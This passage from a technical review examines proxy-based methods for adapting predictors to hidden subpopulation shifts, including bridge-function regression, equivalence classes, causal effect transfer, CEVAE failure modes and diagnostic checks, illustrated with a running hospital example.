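The example relies on an error that oscillates faster as the number of hospitals grows. If Z is income, the probability of disease probably doesn't rise and fall twenty times between the poorest and the richest patients. Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink with more hospitals if the functions are smooth enough, but leave the rate to future work.

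### The two-stage kernel regression

Tsai and colleagues use two stages because regressing the label on the proxy and the concept in one step would produce the disease rate at each proxy value, which is the wrong solution. Both stages are kernel ridge regressions, which predict from a weighted combination of training cases, using a measure of similarity (the kernel) and a penalty on functions that vary too much.

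The first stage estimates the distribution of the proxy given the concept and the features. For any c and x, it gives each training patient i a weight b_i(c,x), so that the weighted proxy readings represent P(S|c,x). The second stage takes another sample of n training patients and chooses the h that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_j\Big(y_j-\sum_i b_i(c_j,x_j)\,h(s_i,c_j)\Big)^2+\lambda\|h\|^2$$

The developer thus compares the label y_j with the average of h over the proxy readings expected for patient j, without using that patient's own reading. Both stages have closed-form solutions. To adapt the predictor, the developer runs another regression on hospital Q's unlabelled files to estimate the distribution of S and C given x, then averages h over that distribution.

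With several hospitals, the first stage estimates P(S|x) separately for each hospital. The second stage pools the labelled patients and fits h(s,x). For classification, the method fits one bridge function per label and picks the label with the highest score.

A practical advantage is that no patient needs both a proxy reading and a label. One set of files could supply neighbourhood incomes and another could supply diagnoses, as long as both contain the features and the concept. The weights v, by contrast, require X, S and Y for the same patients.

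### Comparison with methods that recover the groups

Tsai and colleagues tested their bridge method on Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' simulated task with two groups, and compared it with that team's spectral and autoencoder methods. They used 7,000 training cases and repeated the experiment ten times. As the shift grew, the bridge method's AUROC and accuracy stayed almost constant and close to those of a model trained on labelled test data, while the other two methods got worse. Tsai and colleagues published these results as curves, without numerical values.

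The bridge method had more information, since it used S and C from the test population. To check whether this explained the gap, Tsai and colleagues gave the spectral method the test population's proxy readings, and it did not improve. This is evidence that the proxy readings alone don't explain the gap, but they didn't give the spectral method the concept. They also reduced the proxy to its sign for the autoencoder, while the bridge method used the full value. The comparison therefore suggests that adapting without recovering the groups helps on this task, but it doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of better data.

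A second test used dSprites, a set of simple computer-generated images. The features were the pixels of a 64-by-64 picture of a heart, the hidden variable was the heart's angle of rotation, and the proxy was the cosine of that angle plus noise. With 7,000 training images, the bridge method's error stayed low as the test angles moved into ranges that were rare in training, and nearly matched the error of a model trained on labelled test images.

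However, this task is a weak test of the proxy. The label equals a quarter of the concept, plus noise, plus a term of at most 0.05 that depends on the angle. A developer who has the concept for the test images could ignore the proxy, train a model to predict the concept from the image, and divide the prediction by four. This would probably work almost as well.

### Tests with several training domains

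For the setting without a concept, Tsai and colleagues drew three training domains of 3,200 cases each from the same simulated task. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs. "Best competitor" is the highest score among more than ten other multi-domain methods, none of which uses the proxy to recover the groups.

| Group share in training domains | Group share in test | All training data pooled | Best competitor | Bridge function | Labelled test data |
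|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge function does best in every row, but in the last row its lead is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.0095). It closes 59% of the gap between pooled training and labelled test data in the first row and 22% in the last.

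Another simulation used a continuous hidden variable z between 0 and 1 and two training domains. The method adapted well, although the theory gives no guarantee in this setting. The label is (2z − 1)x, and the proxy s is 2z − 1 plus a little noise, so h(s,x) = sx is an exact bridge function. A regression that favours smooth functions should find something close to it. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would adapt if the relation between the hidden variable and the label were harder.

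### The chest X-ray test

Tsai and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The task is to predict whether an X-ray shows no abnormality. They resampled the training data so that 10% of the women and 90% of the men had no abnormality, then shifted the test data step by step towards the reverse. Age is the proxy, and a numerical summary of the radiologist's report is the concept.

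With the concept, the method recovered much of the performance of a model trained on test data. But the labels in this dataset come from software that reads the same reports, so the concept almost reveals the label. Someone who has the reports for the test population could run the software and get the labels directly.

Without the concept, the method had to rely on age and two training populations, in which one hidden group's share was 10% and 20%. It barely beat ordinary training on the pooled data and did no better than a kernel model that didn't adapt. Tsai and colleagues suggest that there were too few training populations, or that they were too similar for such small samples. The arithmetic supports this, because matching a test population with a 90% share means taking eight times the second training population and subtracting seven times the first. That multiplies the sampling errors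 by the same factors, and each training population had only 250 X-rays. Age may also be too weak a proxy. This was the method's only test on medical data without a concept, so its failure here matters more than its successes in simulations.

### Proxies that cannot distinguish some hidden values

In the dSprites test, the cosine proxy has the same distribution for rotations of 90 and 270 degrees. Rahiminasab and colleagues call a proxy imperfect if some hidden values produce exactly the same distribution of readings, and they group such values into latent equivalence classes. They imagine an expert who inspects drones from several manufacturers and gives the same rating to factories whose quality differs.

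No proxy reading can separate two members of a class, but the readings still carry information about the classes. If O_j is class j, then in domain d

$$P(S\mid x,d)=\sum_j P(Z\in O_j\mid x,d)\,P(S\mid Z\in O_j)$$

The cross-domain rank condition applies to a table of the class probabilities P(Z∈O_j|x,d), with a row for each training domain and a column for each class. The columns must be linearly independent at almost every x. The condition therefore requires at least as many labelled domains as classes, but it does not require as many as there are hidden values. Completeness is stricter because it also requires the observed variables to separate the members of each class.

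Under this condition, the test domain's mix of classes is a weighted combination of the training domains' mixes, possibly with negative weights. Any two bridge functions that agree on every training domain must therefore also agree on the test domain, so the data determine a single prediction.

That prediction can still be wrong. Suppose groups 2 and 3 have identical proxy readings, but their disease rates among patients with features x are 0.2 and 0.6. If every training hospital has equal numbers of the two groups among these patients, every bridge function that fits gives the combined class a rate of 0.4. If the test hospital's patients in that class all belong to group 3, the true rate is 0.6. Rahiminasab and colleagues' assumption of one fixed label value per class holds in the training domains but not in the test domain.

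### Querying proxies and labels

Rahiminasab and colleagues also consider how to choose cases when each proxy reading costs money, for instance because an expert must provide it. Their method, PQAL, starts with 35 cases from each training domain and fits a bridge function with the two-stage regression. In each round it queries the five cases where its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain, getting a proxy reading for all five and a label for two of them. It uses labelled cases from the test domain to adjust the bridge function, with penalties that keep the function close to the original and accurate on the training domains.

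A budget of 60 queries therefore includes 24 labelled cases. This makes the problem easier than the one Tsai and colleagues studied, where the test population has no labels.

Two of the five datasets are simulations, one with a continuous proxy and one with a four-valued proxy. The third consists of dSprites images. The last two take real features from a trial with premature infants (IHDP) and from the American census (Folktables), but Rahiminasab and colleagues simulated the hidden variable, the proxy and the label. The table gives the mean squared error at the largest of five shifts. "Few labels, no proxy" means ordinary training on the training domains plus the labelled test cases.

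| Dataset | Few labels, no proxy | Unadjusted bridge function | PQAL | All test cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Four-valued proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| IHDP | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Folktables | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Across five shift sizes, PQAL had the lowest error of the three practical methods in 22 of 25 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all at the smallest shift. PQAL beat ordinary training with the same number of labels, so the proxy readings or the choice of cases must have helped. On the two simulated datasets, choosing cases by uncertainty also gave lower errors than choosing them at random.

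These results don't test the identification theorem, because the rank condition fails on all five datasets. Each experiment had only two training domains, but the four-valued proxy creates four classes, and the proxies in the other datasets, which are a sine or cosine of the hidden variable plus noise, create infinitely many. In the first dataset, the hidden values 0 and 1 produce the same proxy readings, although the label is −x for one and x for the other, so no bridge function based on that proxy could predict the label correctly for both. The labelled test cases probably account for much of PQAL's advantage over the unadjusted bridge function.

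### Transferring the effect of an intervention

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* needs only the proxy readings from the new domain, less than any of these methods requires. Its direct formula for the causal effect Q(y|do(x)) amounts to averaging a bridge function, computed from several training domains, over the proxy readings of the new domain's whole population.

A prediction concerns people who already have features x, and these people may belong to different groups from everyone else. At hospital Q, 77% of patients with features x are in group 2, compared with 60% of all patients. Averaging the same bridge function over the two sets of proxy readings gives different answers:

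| Quantity at hospital Q | Patients to average over | Share with S=1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a patient with features x | Those with features x | 66% | 0.36 |
| Effect of setting everyone's features to x | All patients | 56% | 0.48 |

A doctor who wants to predict who is ill therefore needs the features and the proxy measured together at hospital Q. Someone deciding whether to change x needs the effect of that change, and estimating it requires only the proxy from hospital Q.

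The method assumes that the rank of P(S|D,x) is at least the number of groups. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* gives a counterexample for when this assumption fails, with three groups and a three-valued proxy. The groups' proxy distributions are (0.23, 0.46, 0.31), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the first is 30% of the second plus 70% of the third. At the chosen x, the label has probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the three groups.

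| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Group shares in the new domain | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Proxy distribution in the new domain | 0.248, 0.496, 0.256 | 0.248, 0.496, 0.256 |
| Effect | 0.39 | 0.367 |

The training data are also the same in both worlds, so nothing observed can distinguish them. The difference between the two worlds is only 0.023, but other group shares produce the same proxy distribution, and across all of them the effect ranges from 0.25 to 0.42. Equivalence classes don't solve this problem, because no two groups have the same distribution of proxy readings and each group therefore forms its own class. The group shares can't be recovered because one group's distribution is a mixture of the others'.

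The method's test on real data is unusually informative because its estimates could be checked against a randomized experiment. The travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order and others in the order chosen by its algorithm. The task was to estimate, using only the searches ordered by the algorithm, how often users would click on a given hotel if it were listed first. Each hotel is a domain, price is the proxy, and the hidden variable is whatever else makes a hotel attractive. With 25 training hotels and 18 target hotels, the average error was 0.044. Ignoring the hidden variable gave 0.051, and treating price as if it were the hidden variable gave 0.053. The improvement is small compared with the method's confidence intervals, which had a median width of 0.14.

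### What each approach must observe and assume

Every approach in the table requires the support condition to hold and the experts to stay the same. All except the bridge functions and the intervention effect also require each group's feature distribution to stay the same. "Distinguishes the groups" means no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

| Approach | Training data | New population | Main further assumptions |
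|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting with recorded groups | X, Y, Z | X | A detector based on X distinguishes the groups |
| Eigenvectors | X, C, S, Y | X | Known number of groups; X affects Y only through C; X and S distinguish the groups; label rates differ between groups |
| Encoder and experts | X, S, Y, or X and D with labels from one domain | A batch of X | Anchors in every group; S or D distinguishes the groups; some restriction on the experts |
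| Weights v | X, S, Y | X | S independent of X and Y within groups; X and S distinguish the groups |
| Bridge function with a concept | X, C, S, Y | X, C, S | X affects Y only through C; completeness; a bridge function exists |
| Bridge function with several domains | X, S, Y from each domain | X, S | At least as many domains as groups, with independent mixes at each x; a bridge function exists |
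| Equivalence classes with queries | X, S, Y from each domain | X, some S, a few Y | At least as many domains as classes, with independent mixes at each x; one label value per class |
| Effect of an intervention | X, S, Y from each domain | S | S distinguishes the groups; at least as many domains as groups, with independent mixes at each x |

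## Where do the two-step methods break down, and can the data show it?

A two-step method estimates the proxy matrix, the group posteriors, the group weights and the experts, and an error in any of them can affect the prediction. Even when every assumption holds, small sampling errors grow as later estimates build on earlier ones.

### How small errors grow

In the running example, 17.6% of hospital P's patients with features x have both the disease and S=1. Suppose the developer's sample gives 18.6% instead, but has the right overall frequencies of the disease and of S=1. An error of this size is ordinary, since even a sample of 1,000 such patients would give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Yet it raises the adapted prediction from 0.36 to 0.42.

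If m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of S=1 in the two groups, an error of δ in that share changes the prediction by

$$\frac{\delta}{m_2-m_1}\times\frac{w_2-w_1}{\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,w_z}$$

The division by m₂ − m₁ comes from inverting the proxy matrix, and the second fraction comes from re-weighting. In the example, they multiply the error by 1.67 and 3.57, or about 6 in total. With a weak proxy, for which S=1 has probability 0.45 in group 1 and 0.55 in group 2, the first multiplier is 10, and the same one-point error changes the prediction by 0.36. The developer would need about 43 times as many patients to match the better proxy's precision. The second multiplier is zero if the mix hasn't changed, so the errors matter most when adapting is most necessary.

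Mistakes at different stages can also add up. Suppose the developer estimates the group-2 posterior at x as 0.15 instead of 0.20, group 2's share at hospital Q as 50% instead of 60%, and its expert as 0.3 instead of 0.2. Separately, these mistakes raise the prediction by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, and together they raise it to 0.53. Errors that come from a single wrong proxy matrix can cancel, as they do when the weights reproduce hospital Q's features and the experts use the proxy, but nothing makes errors from separate sources cancel.

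In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for a method that estimates the subgroup shares in the test population and then re-weights. Error in the estimated shares increases the final classifier's loss at most proportionally, and that error depends on the accuracy of the classifier used to estimate the shares. The bound covers subgroups recorded in the training data, so it doesn't include the inversion of a proxy matrix, which causes much of the error when the proxy is weak.

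### Proxies that depend on more than the group

Suppose the proxy is public insurance, and people who fall ill sometimes lose their jobs and move to it. Having the disease then raises the probability of S=1 from 0.2 to 0.3 in group 1 and from 0.8 to 0.9 in group 2. In the version of the example with one yes-or-no feature, the weights v give 0.43 instead of 0.36. The problem doesn't show in the table of features and proxy readings, because a sound proxy with probabilities 0.29 and 0.82 would produce the same table.

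The harm can be greater when the features influence the proxy. Let X=1 mean that the patient is over 65, and suppose that in both groups these patients are 10 percentage points more likely to live in the region S=1. The weights v then give 0.57, because the calculation wrongly treats the effect of age on region as information about the group.

Prashant and colleagues allow the features X to affect the label Y, or Y to affect X. They note that this means they can't let the proxy S affect Y, because if S affected Y and Y affected X, S would be related to X within each group.

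If the label affects the proxy, the developer can try to correct for this by looking for a reading from before the illness, such as the previous year's insurance. If only age affects the proxy, the developer can estimate a separate proxy matrix for each age band, as long as the other features still separate the groups within a band. With several labelled hospitals, a bridge function can handle both influences, because the developer solves for h separately at each x. In the insurance example, it gives exactly 0.36. This method still requires the distribution of the proxy given the features and the group to be the same at every hospital.

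### Continuous hidden variables and miscounted groups

Income is continuous, so dividing it into two or three groups is already an approximation. How much this matters depends on the method. For the weights v to work at every income z, the change in the mix has to satisfy

$$\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}=\sum_s v_s\,P(s\mid z)$$

With a binary proxy that becomes steadily more likely as income falls, the right-hand side can give the most weight to rich or poor patients, but not to those in the middle, so no v is correct if hospital Q has mostly middle-income patients. A bridge function instead requires the disease rate at each x to be a weighted sum of the proxy probabilities, and this requirement doesn't depend on how the mix changes. It may therefore be the better choice if the developer expects a complicated shift but a simple relation between income and disease.

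Using the wrong number of groups has a similar effect. If a hospital's patients fall into five income groups and the proxy has two values, a model with two groups can fit the proxy perfectly, but its groups are blends of the real ones. Combining two proxies, such as region and occupation, into one variable with more values can help, and the two don't have to be independent of each other within a group.

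### A test with a continuous hidden variable

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail when the hidden variable isn't discrete. Rahiminasab and colleagues tested the encoder-and-experts method on simulated data with a continuous hidden variable between 0 and 1. The label is x times the cube of the hidden variable. The proxy gives the quarter of the range that contains the hidden variable, but noise sometimes replaces this reading with a random one.

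The table gives mean squared errors as the shift grows. "Few test labels" means ordinary training on the training domains plus a few labelled test cases. The last two columns, derived from the equations that generated the data, give the error of a perfectly fitted predictor that doesn't adapt and the lowest error possible for any predictor based on x.

| Mean of the hidden variable in the test population | Encoder and experts | Few test labels | No adaptation, calculated | Best possible, calculated |
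|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0098 | 0.0071 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.0380 | 0.0212 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.1013 | 0.0576 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.2547 | 0.1594 | 0.195 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.4727 | 0.2787 | 0.391 | 0.106 |

Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the mean as approximately fixed and measure the shift by the variance, but their parameters also double the mean, which is about 0.34 in the training domains.

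The comparison puts the encoder-and-experts method at a disadvantage that has little to do with continuity. The method estimates the group weights from test features alone, but the features have the same normal distribution whatever the hidden variable is, so they contain no information about the mix. Its errors are somewhat higher than those of a perfect unadapted predictor, as one would expect from a method that can't adapt and had only 35 training cases from each of two domains.

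The support condition also nearly fails. At the largest shift, 46% of test cases have a hidden value above 0.9, compared with about 0.05% of training cases, so a training sample of 70 would probably contain none.

Most of the competitor's advantage comes from its 24 labelled test cases. Fitting a single line to those and the 70 training cases would give an error of about 0.26 at the largest shift, close to the reported 0.2787. The test shows that the method fails badly when the features don't reveal the group, but not how well it works with a continuous variable that influences the features.

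### Mechanisms that change with the mix

Hospital Q may differ from hospital P in more than its mix of patients. If group 2's disease rate at x is 0.4 in hospital Q instead of 0.2, the correct prediction is 0.51, but every method that carries the experts over from hospital P still gives 0.36. Unlabelled files from hospital Q look the same in both cases.

A change in the features can make adaptation worse than doing nothing. Suppose hospital Q has the same mix as hospital P, with 10% of patients in group 2, but its clerks enter X=1 for 28% of the patients who would have had X=0 at hospital P. Then 52% of the files have X=1, the same percentage as if group 2 made up 60% of patients. The method therefore estimates group 2's share at 60% and lowers the prediction for patients with X=1 from 0.76 to 0.36, when the correct prediction is 0.80.

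Proxy readings from hospital Q would expose this mistake. If group 2 really made up 60% of patients, 56% would have S=1, but the hospital would find only 26%. A developer who can get proxy readings for the test population should therefore compare them with the estimated mix, even if the method doesn't require them.

### A group missing from training

The support condition fails if hospital Q serves a group that never appeared at hospital P. Ying and colleagues show what extra information can make up for a missing group. In their setting, the missing group is a combination of the label and a background variable recorded in both populations, and each such combination has to look the same in both. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs labeled waterbird or landbird, with water or land in the background. The training data contain no waterbirds on water.

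Test photographs with a water background are then a mixture of landbirds, which training covers, and waterbirds, which it doesn't. Let θ be the share of landbirds in that mixture. Among photographs with a water background,

$$Q(\text{waterbird}\mid x)=1-\theta\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A developer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell training photographs from test photographs.

To find θ, Ying and colleagues need an anchor set, a kind of photograph that occurs among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. If such photographs make up 10% of the training photographs with water and 6% of the test ones, θ is 0.6. A photograph equally common in both populations then has a 40% chance of showing a waterbird.

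In simulations, Ying and colleagues' method was more accurate than two simpler ones at every sample size they tried. One of the simpler methods used the training classifier unchanged, and the other assumed ordinary label shift. Their printed error bounds are for the land background, where no group is missing. They describe the other cases as parallel, but the water case also depends on estimating θ from anchors, which the bounds don't cover.

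This approach works because the missing group's label is known by definition. But in the hospital example, a missing income group contains both ill and healthy people. With the same reasoning, the developer could at best estimate how many patients belong to that group, and would still need labels to learn how often they are ill.

### Deep models that fit but give the wrong answer

Neural networks with hidden variables seem to avoid these restrictive assumptions. The best-known model of this type for causal effects is CEVAE, which Louizos, Shalit and colleagues proposed in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017). CEVAE is a variational autoencoder that reconstructs the proxies, the treatment and the outcome from a random code, which stands for the hidden confounder. Louizos and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of the hidden and observed variables could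 be approximately recovered. They listed some cases where this is possible, such as three independent views of the confounder, and warned that training might not find the best solution.

Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether the estimated effect approaches the true one as data accumulate. They did not require the code to match the true confounder, so a failure in their tests means the estimated effect itself is wrong.

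With normal variables, linear relations and a one-dimensional code, the model provably gives the correct effect if training reaches the best solution with unlimited data. A larger network with a ten-dimensional code also seemed to converge to the correct effect. But when the linear model had a two-dimensional code, some starting values led to a wrong effect, although the training objective was indistinguishable from that of a correct model. Reaching the best value of the objective therefore doesn't always give the correct effect. In the failed runs, one dimension of the code reconstructed the proxies, while the treatment and the outcome partly used the other.

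This rarely happened from random starts. Networks of this type tend to leave redundant dimensions of the code unused, which is usually a defect but helped here. When Rissanen and Marttinen prevented this in a linear model with ten dimensions, the estimates became systematically wrong.

CEVAE also failed when its latent variable had a different distribution from the confounder. With a binary confounder and the usual normal latent variable, CEVAE's error stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the matrix method of Miao and colleagues kept improving. A version with a binary latent variable could get the right answer, but it sometimes got stuck during training.

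The failure most relevant to users of proxies occurred when some proxies were near-copies of others. Rissanen and Marttinen took two proxies and added a duplicate of each. Reconstructing a proxy then counted twice in the training objective, so the model used its code to store the proxies instead of the confounder. The estimated effect became the one obtained by treating the proxies as the confounder. Halving the proxies' weight in the objective fixed this, but they could choose that weight only because they knew that every proxy occurred twice. When they hid one column of a real dataset on premature infants and generated the treatment and outcome from it, the same failure occurred, and no single weight reliably corrected it.

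The autoencoder of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also reconstructs the features, so a record with hundreds of overlapping entries might cause similar trouble. Prashant and colleagues' encoder avoids this problem because it reconstructs only the proxy, but it can still learn the wrong groups.

Later work has made similar criticisms and looked for stronger assumptions. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) calls it unreasonable to expect such a network to recover the confounder from simple proxies, and proposes a model that doesn't need to. According to *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022 that broad classes of these models are identifiable under suitable assumptions, even without auxiliary labels. These results don't contradict Rissanen and Marttinen's counterexamples, because they depend on assumptions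 that CEVAE was meant to avoid.

### Checking the proxy and the number of groups

A developer can start with the table of features against proxy readings. In the version with one yes-or-no feature, S=1 occurs in 32% of patients with X=1 and 23% of the others. With 1,000 patients, this difference is about three standard errors from zero, so the proxy and the feature both carry some information about the group. With the weak proxy, the difference is only 1.5 points, and it would take about 45,000 patients to put it as many standard errors from zero.

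With more values, the developer should count the table's singular values that are clearly larger than sampling noise would produce. This count estimates the table's rank, and there must be at least that many groups. There may be more if the proxy fails the rank condition, so a rank of two could mean two groups or twenty.

If the proxy has more values than the number of groups the features suggest, the label allows another check. Under the basic graph, splitting each row of the table by disease status shouldn't raise the rank if the features already distinguish all the groups. If the rank rises, either there are more groups than the features distinguish, or the proxy and the label are related within a group. A binary proxy can't fail this check, because the rank can't rise above two.

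Rahiminasab and colleagues apply the same idea to domains. They estimate the proxy's distribution at a given x in each domain, stack the results and compute an effective rank. In their simulation, the effective rank rose as the proxy became finer. It can't exceed the number of domains, so a low rank may only mean there are too few domains.

With more labelled hospitals than groups, we can also check the experts. In the running example, 32% of hospital P's patients with features x have S=1 and 76% have the disease, while the figures at hospital R are 56% and 48%. The figures for any third hospital have to lie on the line through these two points. If 44% of its patients with features x have S=1, 62% should have the disease. A disease rate of 75% would mean that something other than the mix differs, or that there are more than two groups.

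### Checking the test features

Under latent shift, the test features must be a re-weighting of the groups in training. For two groups and a binary proxy, this means that

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=v_0+(v_1-v_0)\,P(S=1\mid x)$$

so a plot of the ratio against P(S=1|x) should be a straight line. In the running example, patients with P(S=1|x) of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.77 should be 0.72, 1.56 and 5.72 times as common at hospital Q. The developer can estimate the ratio with a classifier that tells the two hospitals' files apart, and doesn't need to recover the groups first.

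With more groups, the developer can re-weight the training files and train a new classifier to distinguish them from the test files. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out files, the fit is poor. This test would detect a new group with unusual features, and many changes in how the hospital records its data. But for the test to work, the features must have more distinguishable values than there are groups. Some mix almost always fits a single yes-or-no feature, which is why the clerks' coding went unnoticed.

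Passing the check doesn't confirm the groups either, since blends of the true groups often reproduce the test features equally well. A clearly negative group weight is more informative, because a real group can't have a negative share. It means that the groups are wrong or that something else has changed, and setting it to zero hides that evidence.

### Testing for anchors

Prashant and colleagues call direct verification of the anchor condition computationally infeasible because there are too many possible feature values. A more basic obstacle is that nobody observes the groups. However, *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the corresponding condition for text is sometimes testable. Its test rejected the existence of anchor words in one of two datasets of monetary policy discussions at the Federal Reserve.

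To see why such a test is possible, suppose there are three groups and the proxy takes three values. Each patient's P(S|x) can then be plotted as a point in a plane, and all the points lie in the triangle whose corners are the rows of M. If every group has anchors, the points reach all three corners, so their outer boundary is a triangle. If the boundary is round or has four corners, at least one group has no anchors. With two groups, the points lie on a line segment, which always has two ends, so the test can never reject.

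A triangular boundary doesn't prove that its corners are real groups. In the earlier example, each of the three lifestyles is shared equally by two of the three groups. Patients whose lifestyle is certain lie at the midpoints of the true triangle's sides, and these points form a smaller triangle whose corners look like perfect anchors.

### Restarts and sensitivity analysis

Training the model from several random starts can show that the answer isn't determined. If two runs fit equally well but give different adapted predictions, the data and the model together allow both. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the answer is determined. In the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, repeated runs agreed far more closely than the data required, so they propose searching for disagreement deliberately. Their method varies how strongly training favours uncertainty about the hidden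 group and keeps the models that still fit. It finds a variety of answers but may miss the most extreme ones.

*Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis* (Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit, 2024) takes a more systematic approach for topic models, looking for the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest across all non-negative factorisations of the word frequencies. We can do the same for the running example. Suppose the developer fits the experts with the proxy and estimates the group weights from proxy frequencies. Across all the matrices that fit the features and the proxy, the adapted prediction ranges from 0.15 to 0.66, so reporting only a prediction of 0.36 would greatly overstate its certainty.

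A developer can also vary an assumption to see how much the predictions depend on it. Suppose the proxy matrix and group posteriors are correct, but within each group the probability of S=1 may differ by up to 10 percentage points between ill and healthy patients. Solving the equations again gives predictions between 0.31 and 0.44. This range shows how much the predictions could change if the disease affected the proxy to that extent, but not whether it does.

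### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled test data can't establish that the experts stayed the same, because the disease rate among people with the same features and group can change without affecting the features or the proxy. Nor can it reveal a new group that has the same distribution of features and proxy as group 2 but a different disease rate.

The developer can test the experts with labels from hospital Q, and a modest number is enough to find a large error. In the example where group 2's disease rate doubles to 0.4, suppose each group's rate is the same at every x. The adapted model then predicts that 48% of hospital Q's patients have the disease, but the true figure is 60%. A random sample of 200 labelled patients would reveal the error about nine times in ten. The predicted overall rate can still be right by accident if one group's disease rate rises and the other's falls,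 so the developer should also compare predictions with outcomes separately for patients who probably belong to each group.

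## When is adapting to the hidden mix better than using one robust model?

Before collecting any labels at hospital Q, a developer has to decide whether adapting is worth the effort. In the running example, it clearly is. At hospital P, 76% of patients with features x have the disease, so answering "yes" for them is right 76% of the time. At hospital Q, "yes" is right only 36% of the time, while the adapted classifier answers "no" and is right 64% of the time. The gain would be smaller for most patients and most hospitals.

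### What decides the gain

As the error formula for two groups showed, adaptation changes a prediction by the gap between the experts times the change in the group posterior. The posterior changes most for patients whose group is uncertain. Suppose the experts are 0.9 and 0.2 for every patient and group 2's share rises from 10% to 60%, as before:

| Group-2 posterior at P | Group-2 posterior at Q | Prediction at P | Correct prediction at Q | Change |
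|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The size of the shift sets a limit for everyone. If r is the ratio of the two group weights, w₂/w₁, no patient's posterior can change by more than

$$\frac{\sqrt r-1}{\sqrt r+1}$$

In the example, r is 13.5 and the limit is 0.57, so our patient is almost the best possible case for adapting. If group 2's share only doubled, from 10% to 20%, r would be 2.25, the limit would be 0.2, and no prediction would change by more than 0.14.

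Adapting may also change the probability without changing the decision. The best answer at x switches from "yes" to "no" only when group 2's share passes 37%. At a hospital where that share is 30%, adapting would improve the probability for this patient but not the yes-or-no answer. Adapting is therefore less useful to someone who only needs yes-or-no answers than to someone who uses the probabilities to weigh harms and benefits.

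### Features that reveal the group

The ideal classifier needs no adaptation if the features fully determine the group, because P(Y|X) then stays the same when the mix changes. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that it also needs none if the features determine the label, because the experts for each group then make the same predictions.

This is a problem when we rely on many features to make the groups identifiable, because adding features can create anchors but also leaves fewer patients for whom adaptation matters. To measure this conflict, suppose all the features together amount to one score that is normally distributed in each group, with the same spread in both. The separation is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. The experts and the shift are the same as before.

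| Separation | Group-2 patients with a posterior above 0.95 at P | Accuracy at Q, unadapted | Accuracy at Q, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 in a million | 49% | 63% |
| 2 | 6% | 62% | 73% |
| 3 | 42% | 75% | 79% |
| 4 | 76% | 81% | 82% |

At a separation of 1, adaptation gains 14 percentage points, but group 2 has almost no anchors, so a method that relies on them would probably find the wrong groups. At a separation of 4, anchors are common, but adaptation gains less than 2 points. The encoder-and-experts method is most useful in between, where the group is obvious for a few patients but not for many others. The eigenvector method, the weights v and bridge functions don't need anchors, so they avoid this trade-off, but they make strong assumptions of their own.

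The table describes ideal classifiers, but a fitted one can need adaptation even when the features reveal the group. Suppose a symptom makes the disease more likely in group 1 and less likely in group 2, and each group's rule is correct for 80% of its patients. A model too simple to combine the symptom with the group can use only one rule. Trained at hospital P, where group 1 makes up 90% of patients, it learns group 1's rule, which is correct for 44% of patients at hospital Q. Trained with the group weights, it learns group 2's rule instead, and its accuracy at Q rises to 56%. A model that can represent both rules would reach 80% at either hospital without any weights.

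A flexible model can also fall short of its ideal performance when a group is rare, because it may learn that group's rule badly. Ordinary training does little to correct this. Weighting the group's patients more heavily can help, but it can't add the information that data from more patients would provide.

### What one prediction for every mix would be

A developer who doesn't trust the estimated mix could choose a prediction that is tolerable for both groups. Worst-group training does this by minimising the error in the group with the highest error. The best such prediction at x is 0.5, which gives each group an expected squared error of 0.25.

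This compromise is better than the original prediction of 0.76 only if group 2's share at the new hospital is above about 22%. At hospital Q, where the correct prediction is 0.36, the compromise is off by 0.14 and the original by 0.40. An adapted prediction is better there if its typical error is below 0.14. With the earlier weak proxy, a one-point sampling error moved the adapted prediction by 0.36, so the compromise would be safer.

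The goal of invariant prediction is to find a rule that holds in every training environment. In this example, no single probability at x is correct for both groups, so an invariant rule would have to use other features whose relation to the disease is the same in both groups, if any exist.

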